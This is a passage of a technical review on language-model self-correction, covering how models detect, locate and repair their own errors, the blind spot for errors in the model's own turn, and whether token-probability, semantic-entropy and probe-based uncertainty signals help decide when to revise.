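Some right answers became wrong even when the model was given the true location of the mistake, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer. The rates at which right answers became wrong are imprecise, since most tasks had only 45 right answers.

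Knowing the location of the mistake multiplied the fix rate by 1.7 to 3.5. Tyen and colleagues concluded that the main bottleneck is finding mistakes rather than correcting them. However, most wrong answers stayed wrong on every task, so repair was also unreliable. The procedure also made repair easier than it is in an ordinary revision, because the software had already removed the mistake and PaLM 2 never had to work out what was wrong with it. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) calls the result "perhaps unsurprising", since continuing from a correct beginning takes the same abilities as writing the first answer.

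Knowing roughly where an error is can still help. Tyen and colleagues simulated locators of varying accuracy and found that, on most tasks, the fix rate exceeded the break rate once the locator was right about 60–70% of the time. By the break-even condition, that is enough only for a model that starts at 50% accuracy, and a stronger model needs a better locator. On the object-tracking task, correction using the true locations would raise accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but even then a model that starts at 99% would drop to 92.8%.

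Tyen and colleagues also trained a smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes, each time using four of the tasks for training and the fifth for testing. The smaller model was more accurate than the prompted larger model on four of the five tasks, but its accuracy ranged from 6.0% to 37.7%, well below the threshold.

Models may locate their own mistakes better when their reasoning is divided into clear steps. Samanta and colleagues had eight open models, with 3 to 120 billion parameters, write one complete step at a time. Each model then identified the first wrong step, and the software returned to the point before it. Larger models located errors more precisely. When the researchers used an answer key to decide which answers needed correction, the procedure produced gains of 15–31%, more than it did on undivided reasoning. They also used the key to decide when to stop, so some of the gain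 may come from repeated attempts. Without the key, the method matched or outperformed methods that rewrite the whole response.

The position of the repaired error still matters in newer models. In *Heterogeneous Strategy Learning in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), GPT-6 Astra located 3,197 errors in failed reasoning by two other recent models and proposed minimal repairs. When only one repair per attempt was allowed, fixing the earliest error gave the highest final accuracy across 329 attempts. An early mistake affects everything that follows, so a single uncertainty score for the whole answer leaves out useful information about where the error is. Because a stronger model supplied both the location and the repair, the experiment did not test whether the two weaker models could have found the errors themselves.

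### Whether stronger models repair fewer of their errors

Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured detection and repair on 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. The three models were DeepSeek-Chat, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, all of them old by the time of publication. Each model revised only its wrong answers:

| Model | First-answer accuracy | Errors detected | Errors repaired | 95% confidence interval for repair |
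|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 17 of 30 (56.7%) | 5 of 30 (16.7%) | 6–35% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 137 of 168 (81.5%) | 45 of 168 (26.8%) | 20–34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 15 of 148 (10.1%) | 43 of 148 (29.1%) | 22–37% |

The strongest model had the lowest fix rate, which Li calls the accuracy-correction paradox. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors. Calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. However, the models labeled their own errors, and nobody checked the labels against human judgments.

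There are too few data to establish the paradox. DeepSeek made only 30 errors, and its confidence interval overlaps those of the other two models. If its true fix rate had been 27.8%, the other two models' combined rate, it would have had about a 12% chance of repairing five or fewer errors.

A model that solves 94% of the problems has mostly hard ones left to correct, while a weaker model also gets second attempts at easier ones. Even a real difference in repair rates would therefore not mean that stronger models are worse at repair. A fairer comparison would have the models revise errors on the same problems.

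The detection rates are also hard to interpret. Li tested detection only on wrong answers, so a model that called every answer wrong would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5's 81.5% could reflect good judgment or a habit of finding fault, and telling which would require its false-alarm rate on right answers. Claude repaired 43 errors but detected only 15 in the separate detection test, so it repaired at least 28 that it had not flagged. Li suggests that some models fix errors by solving the problem again, without recognising what was wrong.

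Because the models did not revise any right answers, the break rates are unknown. At DeepSeek's accuracy and fix rate, a break rate above about 1.1% would make revision harmful. For GPT-3.5, the threshold is about 13.6%.

With up to three rounds of reflection, the fix rates rose to 67.9% for GPT-3.5 and 60.8% for Claude, but only to 20.0% for DeepSeek. These figures use each model's best round, which a system could not identify without an answer key. Additional rounds could also turn correct answers into wrong ones.

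Li also had the models locate their errors and then use the locations as hints. The fix rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and from 29.1% to 12.8% for Claude. The paper describes hints as harmful to all three models, but DeepSeek's repairs rose from five to eight. Tyen and colleagues found that correct locations help, so GPT-3.5 and Claude probably did worse because they often pointed to the wrong step. A misleading uncertainty signal, like a misleading hint, could be worse than none.

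### Revision when the model knows that its answer is wrong

An oracle label removes the need to detect an error, so the model only has to locate and repair it. *More Yap Less Meaning* reports experiments of this kind on eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and five sets of mathematical and reasoning questions. After a wrong answer, the model saw its reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences that did not reveal the answer. It then tried the question again with the hint.

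Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, even though the procedure retried only wrong answers and so could not make any right answers wrong. Many hints were too general or contained faulty logic, and longer hints tended to go with smaller gains. The average gain does not give the fix rate, which also depends on starting accuracy. A 4.4-point gain would mean repairing 22% of errors for a model that started at 80% accuracy, but only about 6% for one that started at 30%.

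A simpler version, which told the model only that its previous answer was wrong, gave an average gain of 2.45 points. Much of this came from questions with few possible answers. On yes/no questions about sports, where rejecting one answer leaves only the other, one model gained 11.0 points. The gains on GSM8K ranged from 0.15 to 2.65 points. The retry prompt asked for just the final answer, which may have discouraged the models from reasoning through the problem again.

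Larger models do better but also get stuck. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 up to ten further attempts at questions they had answered wrongly. The Llama models were either told only that their answer was wrong or given detailed feedback by a model that had access to the correct answer. On the 2024 AIME, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% with detailed feedback, 26.7 points higher than without it. Even with detailed feedback, all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using the feedback fully. On multiple-choice questions, they often repeated one or two options they had already been told were wrong.

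A description of the problem gives a model more information for repairing its answer than a verdict that the answer is wrong. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares revisions made with and without a user's feedback. With feedback, the share of cases in which a large model resolved the user's issue rose from 70% to 89%, and a small model's share rose from 26% to 53%.

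These results put a limit on what an uncertainty signal can achieve. Suppose a model revises only the answers that the signal flags. Let the hit rate be the share of wrong answers it flags, and the false-alarm rate the share of right answers it flags. If the fix and break rates apply equally to all flagged answers, then:

accuracy after = accuracy before + (1 − accuracy before) × hit rate × fix rate − accuracy before × false-alarm rate × break rate

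A perfect signal has a hit rate of 1 and a false-alarm rate of 0, so it gives the same information as an oracle label. It would raise a model's accuracy from 70% to 76% if the fix rate were 20%. With the same fix rate, a signal that catches 80% of the errors but also flags 10% of the right answers would raise accuracy to only 71.3% if the model changed half of the right answers it revised to wrong ones. If the fix rate is zero, no signal can raise accuracy, although a system could still use one to withhold doubtful answers or pass them to a person.

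The limit applies to a model with fixed abilities. Training could raise the fix rate, and a signal that points to a particular step could help more than one that rates the whole answer. An experiment that trains a model with uncertainty scores should therefore measure how well the model revises with oracle labels. If the model revises poorly even with those labels, a more accurate score will not solve the problem.

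### The same error in the model's turn and the user's turn

A model may be able to correct an error but fail to do so because the error is in its own text. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by putting the same wrong answer to the same question either in the user's message, for the model to reply to, or at the start of the model's own response, for the model to continue. Hidden markers in the chat identify which text came from the user and which from the model.

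The benchmark has three parts. One contains 286 very easy questions with wrong answers, such as "1 + 1 = 3". Another contains 1,313 GSM8K solutions into which GPT-4.1 inserted a mistake. The last has 448 solutions to harder mathematical problems with mistakes that language models had made naturally. Tsui defined the blind spot as:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn)

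A value of 0 means that the position makes no difference, and a value of 1 means that the model corrects errors only when they come from the user. The average was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not write long reasoning before answering. Claude Sonnet 4, a closed model, had a blind spot of 41.4%. The average accuracies of the open models were as follows, with the last column showing the effect of adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn:

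| Part of the benchmark | Error in model's turn | Error in user's turn | Model's turn, with "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 49.9% | 91.0% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K with inserted errors | 18.3% | 88.1% | 79.6% |
| Harder problems | 20.0% | 62.0% | 50.4% |

Adding "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, with no training. "But" and "However" also helped, though less. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not do so unprompted. However, every answer in the benchmark was wrong, so the test doesn't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. The experiments with "Are you sure?" suggest this is a real risk.

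The blind spot is also much less informative about errors that models make themselves. Tsui collected mistakes that three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented each model with its own mistakes as if they came from the user. The models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. Qwen2.5-7B reached the right answer in 89.5% of GSM8K cases with inserted errors, but in only 6.4% of cases with its own errors, which came from a separate collection that included olympiad problems. Excluding the hardest problems raised the second figure to only 12.5%. The model can already solve many of the problems with inserted errors, but it tends to make its own errors on problems it can't solve.

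Tsui's test also differs from an ordinary request for revision. When the error was in the model's turn, the model had to interrupt itself partway through a response to correct it, but when the error was in the user's turn, the model began a new response, as it does when someone asks it to reconsider. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of where the text appeared. The blind spot is therefore better evidence about correction within a single response than about revision on request.

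### Possible causes of the blind spot

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used in fine-tuning. In five common collections of ordinary training examples, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However", which often introduce a correction. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the median examples contained 30 and 170 such words. Ordinary examples mostly show polished answers and rarely include an error followed by its correction. The reasoning models that Tsui tested had small or negative blind spots.

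Tsui recorded the model's internal state at the last token of the error and averaged the difference between errors in the model's own turn and errors in the user's turn. Subtracting this difference while the model processed an error in its own turn made its state more like the one it had for a user's error. On GSM8K, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 31.4%, compared with 65.2% when the error was in the user's turn. A random change of the same size raised it to only 2.8%. How the network represents the speaker therefore helps determine whether it corrects an error. Adding "Wait" barely changed the state in this direction, so "Wait" must work mainly in some other way, perhaps because it often comes before a correction in the training text.

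Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They use a number called the spectral radius to measure whether a small disturbance in the network's state grows or fades as the model writes. They claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when this number is at least 1, and report 1.31 for Llama-3-8B and 0.74 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Other researchers can measure this number too, but the theory has serious flaws. It treats an error in the model's turn as an internal disturbance and an error in the user's turn as fixed text, whereas Tsui inserted both as fixed text. The proof about correction words derives an upper limit on the strength of their effect, then presents it as a minimum. The resulting threshold is also meaningless when the spectral radius is 1 or more, which is where the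 theory places the blind spot.

Tsui tested the training-data explanation more directly by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. This reduced the blind spot by 76.0% on average. Over 98% of the examples were not mathematical, yet the model improved on mathematical problems, so it had probably learned a general habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematics. Its accuracy with the error in its own turn changed as follows:

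| Part of the benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Very easy questions | 13.6% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K with inserted errors | 1.9% | 36.3% |
| Harder problems | 2.0% | 23.2% |

The blind spot is a ratio, so it can also shrink because the model gets worse at correcting the user's errors. This happened on two parts of the benchmark, where accuracy fell from 79.7% to 67.8% on the easy questions and from 65.2% to 55.6% on GSM8K. But the drops were much smaller than the gains in the table, so most of the improvement was real. As with "Wait", the test included no right answers, so the fine-tuned model's break rate is unknown. It is also unclear whether the improvement would extend to errors the model makes naturally. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on artificial errors did not reliably correct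 their natural ones.

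## Uncertainty signals and their use without training

A system in ordinary use has no answer key, but it can estimate how likely each answer is to be wrong and request a revision only when the risk looks high. It can also put the estimate into the revision prompt as a number. Neither use changes the model's parameters. The benefit depends on how well the estimate separates wrong answers from right ones and on how the system handles the answers it flags.

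### Token probabilities and entropy

The signals that require the least computation use the probabilities that a model produces as it writes. Let p1, …, pm be the probabilities of the m tokens in an answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Reliability of Large Language Models by Leveraging Uncertainty-Aware In-Context Learning*, compared four ways of combining these probabilities into one number. A higher number means more uncertainty, and log is the natural logarithm.

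Suppose a model writes "New South Wales" as three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36 and their average is 0.733. Suppose also that the model could have written "It is New South Wales", where the two extra tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and the other three keep theirs. The four measures give these scores:

| Measure | Formula | "New South Wales" | "It is New South Wales" |
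|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | −log(min(p1, …, pm)) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average | −log((p1 + … + pm) / m) | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Length-normalised product | −(1/m) × log(p1 × … × pm) | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| Log-sum | −log(p1 × … × pm) | 1.02 | 1.06 |

The words "It is" add no information about the place, yet they make the answer look much more certain when scored by the average or the length-normalised product. The log-sum instead grows with every token, so long answers look doubtful. Yang and colleagues limited this effect by scoring only the sentence that states the answer. Filler words do not affect the minimum, but it gives an answer with five doubtful tokens the same score as an answer with one.

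Token entropy also takes into account the tokens that the model did not choose. If q1, q2, … are the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary at one step, then:

entropy = −(q1 × log q1 + q2 × log q2 + …)

A token with a probability of 0.5 may have one alternative, also at 0.5, or fifty alternatives at 0.01 each. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 2.65 in the second. To score a whole answer, researchers usually take the mean or maximum entropy of its tokens.

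### Signals that need more questions, samples or training

All of these measures partly reflect uncertainty about wording. If a model splits its probability between "New South Wales" and "NSW", each gets a lower probability, even though both name the same place. Other signals are meant to measure uncertainty about the answer itself.

Stated confidence is a number, such as a percentage, that the model reports when prompted. Another measure, called P(True), comes from the model's probabilities instead of its text. It is the probability the model gives the token "True" when shown the question and its own answer and asked whether the answer is true or false.

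A system can also sample several answers to the same question and measure the share that agree with the main answer. Semantic entropy extends this to free text. The system groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups' shares. If ten samples fall into groups of seven, two and one, the semantic entropy is 0.80. It is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if all ten differ. *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs* (Grace and Wang, 2026) treats two answers as equivalent if a smaller language model judges that each implies the other.

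A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal states as input. Researchers train it on labelled examples and leave the language model unchanged. In *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether the semantic entropy of a model's answers would be high or low, so that they would need only one answer instead of many samples.

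The signals differ greatly in what they cost and in the access they require:

| Signal | Extra computation per answer | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and entropy | Almost none | The model's probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A few tokens or one short call | Text only |
| P(True) | One call that produces one token | The probability of "True" |
| Agreement among samples | One full answer per sample | A way to match answers |
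| Semantic entropy | One full answer per sample, plus comparisons of meaning | A way to judge equivalence |
| Probe | Almost none | Internal states and training examples for the probe |

### How well the signals separate right from wrong answers

The usual measure of a signal's quality is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right answer, with ties counting as half. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect signal has an AUROC of 1, and a random one 0.5.

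The curve in the name comes from trying every possible threshold. Each threshold flags some share of the wrong answers and some share of the right ones, and the curve plots the first share against the second. AUROC therefore measures only how well the scores rank the answers, not how well calibrated they are. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated overall, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

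Yang and colleagues compared the four token-probability measures on science questions before fine-tuning models on the scores. The choice of measure made little difference, with AUROCs ranging from 0.67 to 0.71. The log-sum had the highest AUROC for both models, at about 0.70.

Grace and Wang compared a wider set of signals on four models that answer questions about recordings of speech, music and other sounds. For multiple-choice questions, the probability of the first token, which is the letter of the chosen option, did best on average, with an AUROC of 0.740. Semantic entropy over ten samples reached 0.708 but took far more computation. Asking the model whether the recording supported its answer gave an average of about 0.59, but the results varied widely. On one benchmark, the AUROC was 0.91 for one model and 0.27 for another, which means that the second model tended to endorse its wrong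 answers more strongly than its right ones.

When Grace and Wang removed the answer options, semantic entropy and the highest token entropy in the response detected errors about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.697 and 0.694. The first token was less informative because the important words may come later. In another test, they kept the answer options but withheld the recording. The uncertainty scores rose, as they should when the model lacks the evidence it needs, but they became less useful for finding errors, with AUROC falling by about 0.10 on average.

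Stated confidence did much worse in a test on mathematical reasoning. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, had four open models of 7 to 15 billion parameters report two percentages after every step, one for their confidence in the step and one for their confidence that the whole solution was on track. Claude Opus 5.5, given a reference solution, then located the first wrong step. At that step, the models' average confidence that the solution was on track was between 95.1% and 99.9%. That confidence fell by ten points or more in 8.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B and in at most 1.6% for the others.

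Theron counted the first wrong step and everything after it as off track. Under this rule, a step's position alone predicted whether it was off track with an AUROC of about 0.7, because later steps are more likely to follow an error. Among steps at the same position, stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.50–0.56. The experiment excluded problems that a model solved on every attempt or on none, where confidence might be more informative.

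### The value of revising only flagged answers

The earlier formula for revising only flagged answers can be written as a gain in accuracy. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of wrong answers that the signal flags (the hit rate), and r the share of right answers that it flags (the false-alarm rate). Then:

gain = (1 − a) × h × f − a × r × b

Here f and b are the fix and break rates among flagged answers. They may differ from the rates for all answers, since uncertain answers could be easier than confident ones to fix when wrong and to break when right.

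For example, a model might have an accuracy of 70%, a signal that flags 60% of its wrong answers, and fix and break rates of 30% each. The first term is then 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.054, a gain of 5.4 points. If the signal also flags 30% of the right answers, the second term is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063, a loss of 6.3 points, and accuracy falls by 0.9 points overall. If it flags only 10% of the right answers, the loss shrinks to 2.1 points and accuracy rises by 3.3 points. Revising every answer at the same rates would lower accuracy by 12 points.

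Revising the flagged answers raises accuracy when more than b / (f + b) of them are wrong. If the fix and break rates are equal, more than half must be wrong. The share is 46% in the case above where revision lowered accuracy, and 72% in the case where it raised accuracy.

If the scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, the example that loses points corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 and the one that gains points to about 0.86. Most of the averages that Grace and Wang report are close to 0.71. A stricter threshold can help even a signal this weak. If it flags only 10% of the right answers, it also flags about 31% of the wrong ones, and the loss of 0.9 points becomes a gain of about 0.7, although most errors then go unflagged.

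Results from a small experiment by Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Matters*, fit this pattern. They asked GPT-3.5 each of 100 GSM8K questions ten times and classed 87 questions as confident because the answers agreed, and the other 13 as unconfident. They then told the model that its answer contained problems and asked it to find them and improve the answer. Accuracy fell from 82.75% to 77.35% on the confident questions but rose from 27.69% to 39.23% on the unconfident ones. Revising every answer lowered overall accuracy from 75.6% to 72.4%, while revising only the unconfident answers raised it to 77.1%.

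These figures imply that disagreement flagged about 39% of the wrong answers and fewer than 5% of the right ones. The other wrong answers were consistent across runs, so disagreement could not flag them. The gain comes from only 13 questions and required ten answers to each question. A majority vote over those ten answers would need no revision, so it is the natural comparison.

### Regenerating code when the model is uncertain

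Rakasi and colleagues tested an uncertainty trigger on three small code models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. Each model first wrote a program by always choosing the most probable token. A probe then read the network's internal state near the end of the program. If the predicted uncertainty was above a threshold, the software sampled a new program, and it repeated this until the uncertainty fell below the threshold or the model had made five attempts. For comparison, another version sampled new programs until one passed the tests. The problems came from HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, and BigCodeBench, a harder set that requires software libraries. The percentages of problems solved were these:

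| Model and benchmark | First program | Regenerated when uncertain | Regenerated until tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HumanEval | 39 | 29 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, HumanEval | 81 | 77 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, HumanEval | 61 | 58 | 87 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, BigCodeBench | 27.1 | 23.9 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, BigCodeBench | 29.7 | 25.8 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, BigCodeBench | 18.1 | 23.9 | 38.1 |

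The uncertainty trigger lowered accuracy in five of the six settings and took 2.5 to 4.6 times as long as writing one program. Regenerating the program until it passed the tests raised accuracy in all six. Rakasi and colleagues conclude that uncertainty signals may help decide when to run resource-intensive tests but cannot replace them.

The individual losses are small. The HumanEval comparison used only 31 problems, so two of the three losses there are one problem each. On BigCodeBench, which had 155 problems, the losses were five and six problems, and the gain was nine. The only model that gained had the lowest starting accuracy and therefore the fewest correct programs to lose.

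The comparison with tests is also uneven. Regeneration stops when a program passes all of the benchmark's tests, and the same tests determine whether the program counts as right. Test results therefore work like oracle labels, and regeneration can never lower accuracy.

The same problem affects the study's ranking of uncertainty signals. The best measure, which the paper calls P(True), had correlations with correctness of 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30 for the three models, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Rakasi and colleagues computed it by sampling several programs for each problem, running the tests and taking the share that passed, which is different from the P(True) defined earlier. Their measure uses test results to predict test results, and a system that could run the tests would not need the prediction.

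The other signals had much weaker correlations in most cases. The probes' correlations had magnitudes of 0.20, 0.48 and 0.42. The weakest was for Llama-3.2-3B, which also lost the most on HumanEval. The probes predicted high semantic entropy fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88, but a program can have high semantic entropy and still be correct.

The method of repair probably contributed to the losses too. When triggered, it replaced the model's most probable program with a random sample, which can easily be worse, and gave the model no description of an error. The experiment therefore tests when to try again, and is weaker evidence about whether a model can use an uncertainty signal to revise an existing answer.

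### Showing a model its own score

Grace and Wang took a more direct approach, putting one uncertainty score in the revision prompt along with the question and the model's previous answer. Some versions of the prompt also included a summary of how scores related to accuracy, or thirty worked examples. Accuracy fell by 10.4–12.3 percentage points. Asking the models to reason before revising increased the loss to as much as 23.6 points.

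Grace and Wang conclude that the models do not reliably use their own uncertainty to correct themselves. They describe the experiment briefly and give only the overall losses in accuracy, so we do not know how often revision fixed wrong answers or broke correct ones. It is also unclear how much of the loss came from the score, because asking many models to reconsider lowers their accuracy even without a score. A fair test would compare the same revision prompt with a true score, a random score and no score.

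Theron came closer to such a test on mathematical problems. After the first wrong step in a solution, the software replaced both of the model's stated percentages with 95% or with 10%, and the model continued from there. It did the same after right steps in error-free solutions. The percentages of continuations that reached the right answer were as follows. The last column applies the break-even rule to these figures and gives the smallest share of flagged steps that must be wrong for the low score to help:

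| Model | Wrong step, 95% | Wrong step, 10% | Right step, 95% | Right step, 10% | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 27.5 | 92.6 | 89.1 | 36% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.6 | 20.8 | 81.8 | 68.8 | 56% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 8.4 | 69.7 | 62.1 | 67% |
| Phi-4 | 2.0 | 24.5 | 93.8 | 75.7 | 45% |

All four models therefore responded to a low score without training. Llama recovered more often after a score of 10% than after 50%, but the two scores worked about equally well for the other three models. When the prompt also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps if the on-track score was below 50%, the recovery rate after a score of 10% rose to 38.0% for Qwen, 32.5% for Llama and 38.5% for Phi-4. These rates were nearly as high as when the models were told outright that the step contained an error.

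A low score after a right step reduced accuracy. When instructed to re-examine, Llama rechecked its earlier work in 91.7% of continuations from right steps, and only 53.4% of them reached the right answer. The models took a low score as evidence of an error, whether or not the step was wrong. A system would therefore need a signal accurate enough to meet the break-even share, but the models' own stated confidence was close to random.

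This may explain part of the difference from the audio results. Theron placed the low score exactly where a judge with a reference solution had found the error, whereas Grace and Wang used real scores, which are often high for right answers and low for wrong ones. Their models also had to revise a finished answer, while Theron's could change an answer while still writing it. Since the models and tasks differed too, we cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

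### Prompts that make revision depend on confidence

A prompt can leave the decision to the model. Li and colleagues' "If-or-Else" prompt tells the model to keep its answer if it is very confident and to update it otherwise. If the answer changes, a further prompt points out that the model has given two different answers and asks for the best one. The average accuracies over five benchmarks were these:

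| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | If-or-Else | If-or-Else and final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (June 2023) | 70.3 | 66.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 |
| GPT-3.5 (November 2023) | 67.9 | 64.4 | 68.1 | 69.8 |
| GPT-4 | 85.1 | 82.5 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
| Mistral-Medium | 74.8 | 57.7 | 75.2 | 75.3 |

The gains over the first answer were 0.5 to 3.4 points, much smaller than those over the "find problems" prompt. Making the final choice takes an extra model call for every answer that changed.

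We calculated the fix and break rates for the newer GPT-3.5 model on GSM8K from the published shares of changed answers. The "find problems" prompt fixed about 21% of the wrong answers and broke 8.6% of the right ones. The If-or-Else prompt, without the final choice, fixed slightly fewer wrong answers, about 18%, but broke only 3.4% of the right ones. Its benefit thus came from breaking fewer right answers, and it left nearly 90% of all answers unchanged.

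Li and colleagues take this as evidence that models can assess their own confidence. On the 100 questions they asked ten times, the model's decision to keep or change an answer matched the consistency of its answers in 95 cases. However, the wording of the prompt may account for much of the gain. Liu and colleagues name two critical factors in successful self-correction, unbiased wording and a temperature of zero. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding "please" raised accuracy by 0.8 points, removing "very" from "very confident" lowered it by 0.7, and adding an instruction to find problems lowered it by 1.2. A clearer test would compare the prompt with an equally mild one that lets the model keep its answer for a reason other than confidence.

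A program can also use the model's probabilities to make the decision. *Reinforcement Inference* (2026) accepts a multiple-choice answer only if its token entropy is low and its highest option probability is high. Otherwise, the model gets a second prompt saying that it was not confident and should think again, without revealing whether it was right. On questions with ten options, the entropy threshold is 0.8, about 35% of the maximum. Unlike asking "Are you sure?" after every answer, the second prompt carries some information because it follows only uncertain answers.

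ConFix applies the idea to single facts in long answers. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction*, split an answer into separate facts, a step for which they suggest a strong external model such as GPT-4, and estimated the model's confidence in each. The model then revised facts with below-average confidence, using the high-confidence facts as reference material. The software accepted a change if it raised the model's confidence in the fact. GPT-4 judged the revisions:

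| Model | Facts revised | Improved | Unchanged | Made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 108 | 46.3% | 24.1% | 29.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 83 | 49.4% | 28.9% | 21.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 207 | 6.8% | 12.6% | 80.7% |
| Llama-2-13B | 418 | 53.4% | 19.6% | 27.1% |

Improvements clearly outnumbered regressions for three models, and Vicuna-7B revised too few facts to judge. However, the method missed most errors, detecting 30.6% of the wrong facts for Llama-2-13B and less than 14% for every other model. The high-confidence facts that the model uses as a reference can also be wrong.

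Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure of Llama-2-7B to poor calibration, but their data only partly support this. They measured calibration by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and correctness. On one of their two datasets, when the models stated their confidence, the gap was 0.261 for Llama-2-7B and 0.254 for Vicuna-13B, a tiny difference for two models with such different results. Llama-2-7B may simply have been worse at rewriting facts, or it may have become more confident in its false revisions, which the acceptance rule would have let through.

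### Intervening before the answer is finished

A system can also act on uncertainty while the model is still writing. *Reflective Confidence* (2025) describes a method that pauses generation when the confidence of a group of recent tokens falls below a threshold. The model then receives the problem, its partial solution and an instruction to criticise and correct that solution. The software appends the model's correction to the partial solution, and the model continues from there.

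The method in *Self-Reflective Generation at Test Time* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) intervenes even earlier, before the doubtful token appears. It tracks the entropy of the last 25 tokens. If the entropy for the next token is more than four standard deviations above the recent average, it pauses generation and calculates a small correction to the network's final internal state. Three optimisation steps balance making the next token more certain with keeping the text already written probable. Without the second aim, the model might settle on a common but meaningless word. The correction applies only to that one token and is then discarded.

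On the 2024 AIME, this method raised the average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from 49.3% to 61.3%, and that of Qwen3-32B from 76.7% to 82.7%. Self-Refine, which criticises and rewrites the complete answer, reached 52.0% and 76.7% on the same two models, respectively. On 100 mathematical problems, the new method took 12.0 seconds per problem with one model, compared with 10.2 seconds for ordinary generation and 23.2 for Self-Refine. The new method works only on models whose internal states are accessible.

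The AIME has only 30 problems, and the gains were less consistent when the model always chose the most probable token. In that setting, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gained 13.3 points on the AIME but nothing on another competition set. It is also unclear how much the trigger contributes. SLOT, a related method, calculates one correction from the question and doesn't need an uncertain token to trigger it. It matched Mu and colleagues' method on the AIME with two of the four models and did slightly better with a third on the other competition set. Mu and colleagues' method still did better in most comparisons, and combining the two methods did better than either alone on three benchmarks.

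This method prevents errors rather than correcting them, because it acts before the model has given an answer. The entropy spikes often fell on words such as "so", "but" and "maybe", where the reasoning could take a new direction. A false alarm at such a point may change only one word and still let the model reach the right answer, whereas one after a finished answer can make the model replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

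### Why a gate helps in some settings and fails in others

The formula suggests that one difference between the successes and the failures is how often the method breaks right answers. The If-or-Else prompt left most answers unchanged, and Mu and colleagues altered single tokens. In the code experiment, by contrast, a false alarm replaced a whole program with a random sample. The positive reports do not show that their signals were better at finding errors. ConFix missed most errors, and the If-or-Else prompt fixed fewer wrong answers than the prompt it replaced.

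Differences in models and tasks make it hard to compare these studies with one another. Zhang offers a more controlled comparison by applying one type of gate to 82 combinations of model and task. The gate is a small classifier that looks at the first answer, including the model's confidence and whether the answer has a readable format, and decides whether to request a revision. It needs labelled questions for its own training, but the language model stays unchanged. These were some of the accuracies, in percent. BoolQ consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and Corr2Cause asks whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim:

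| Model and task | First answer | Revise everything | Revise if the gate says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8 | 72.3 | 86.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4 | 43.0 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Corr2Cause | 66.6 | 77.8 | 71.3 |
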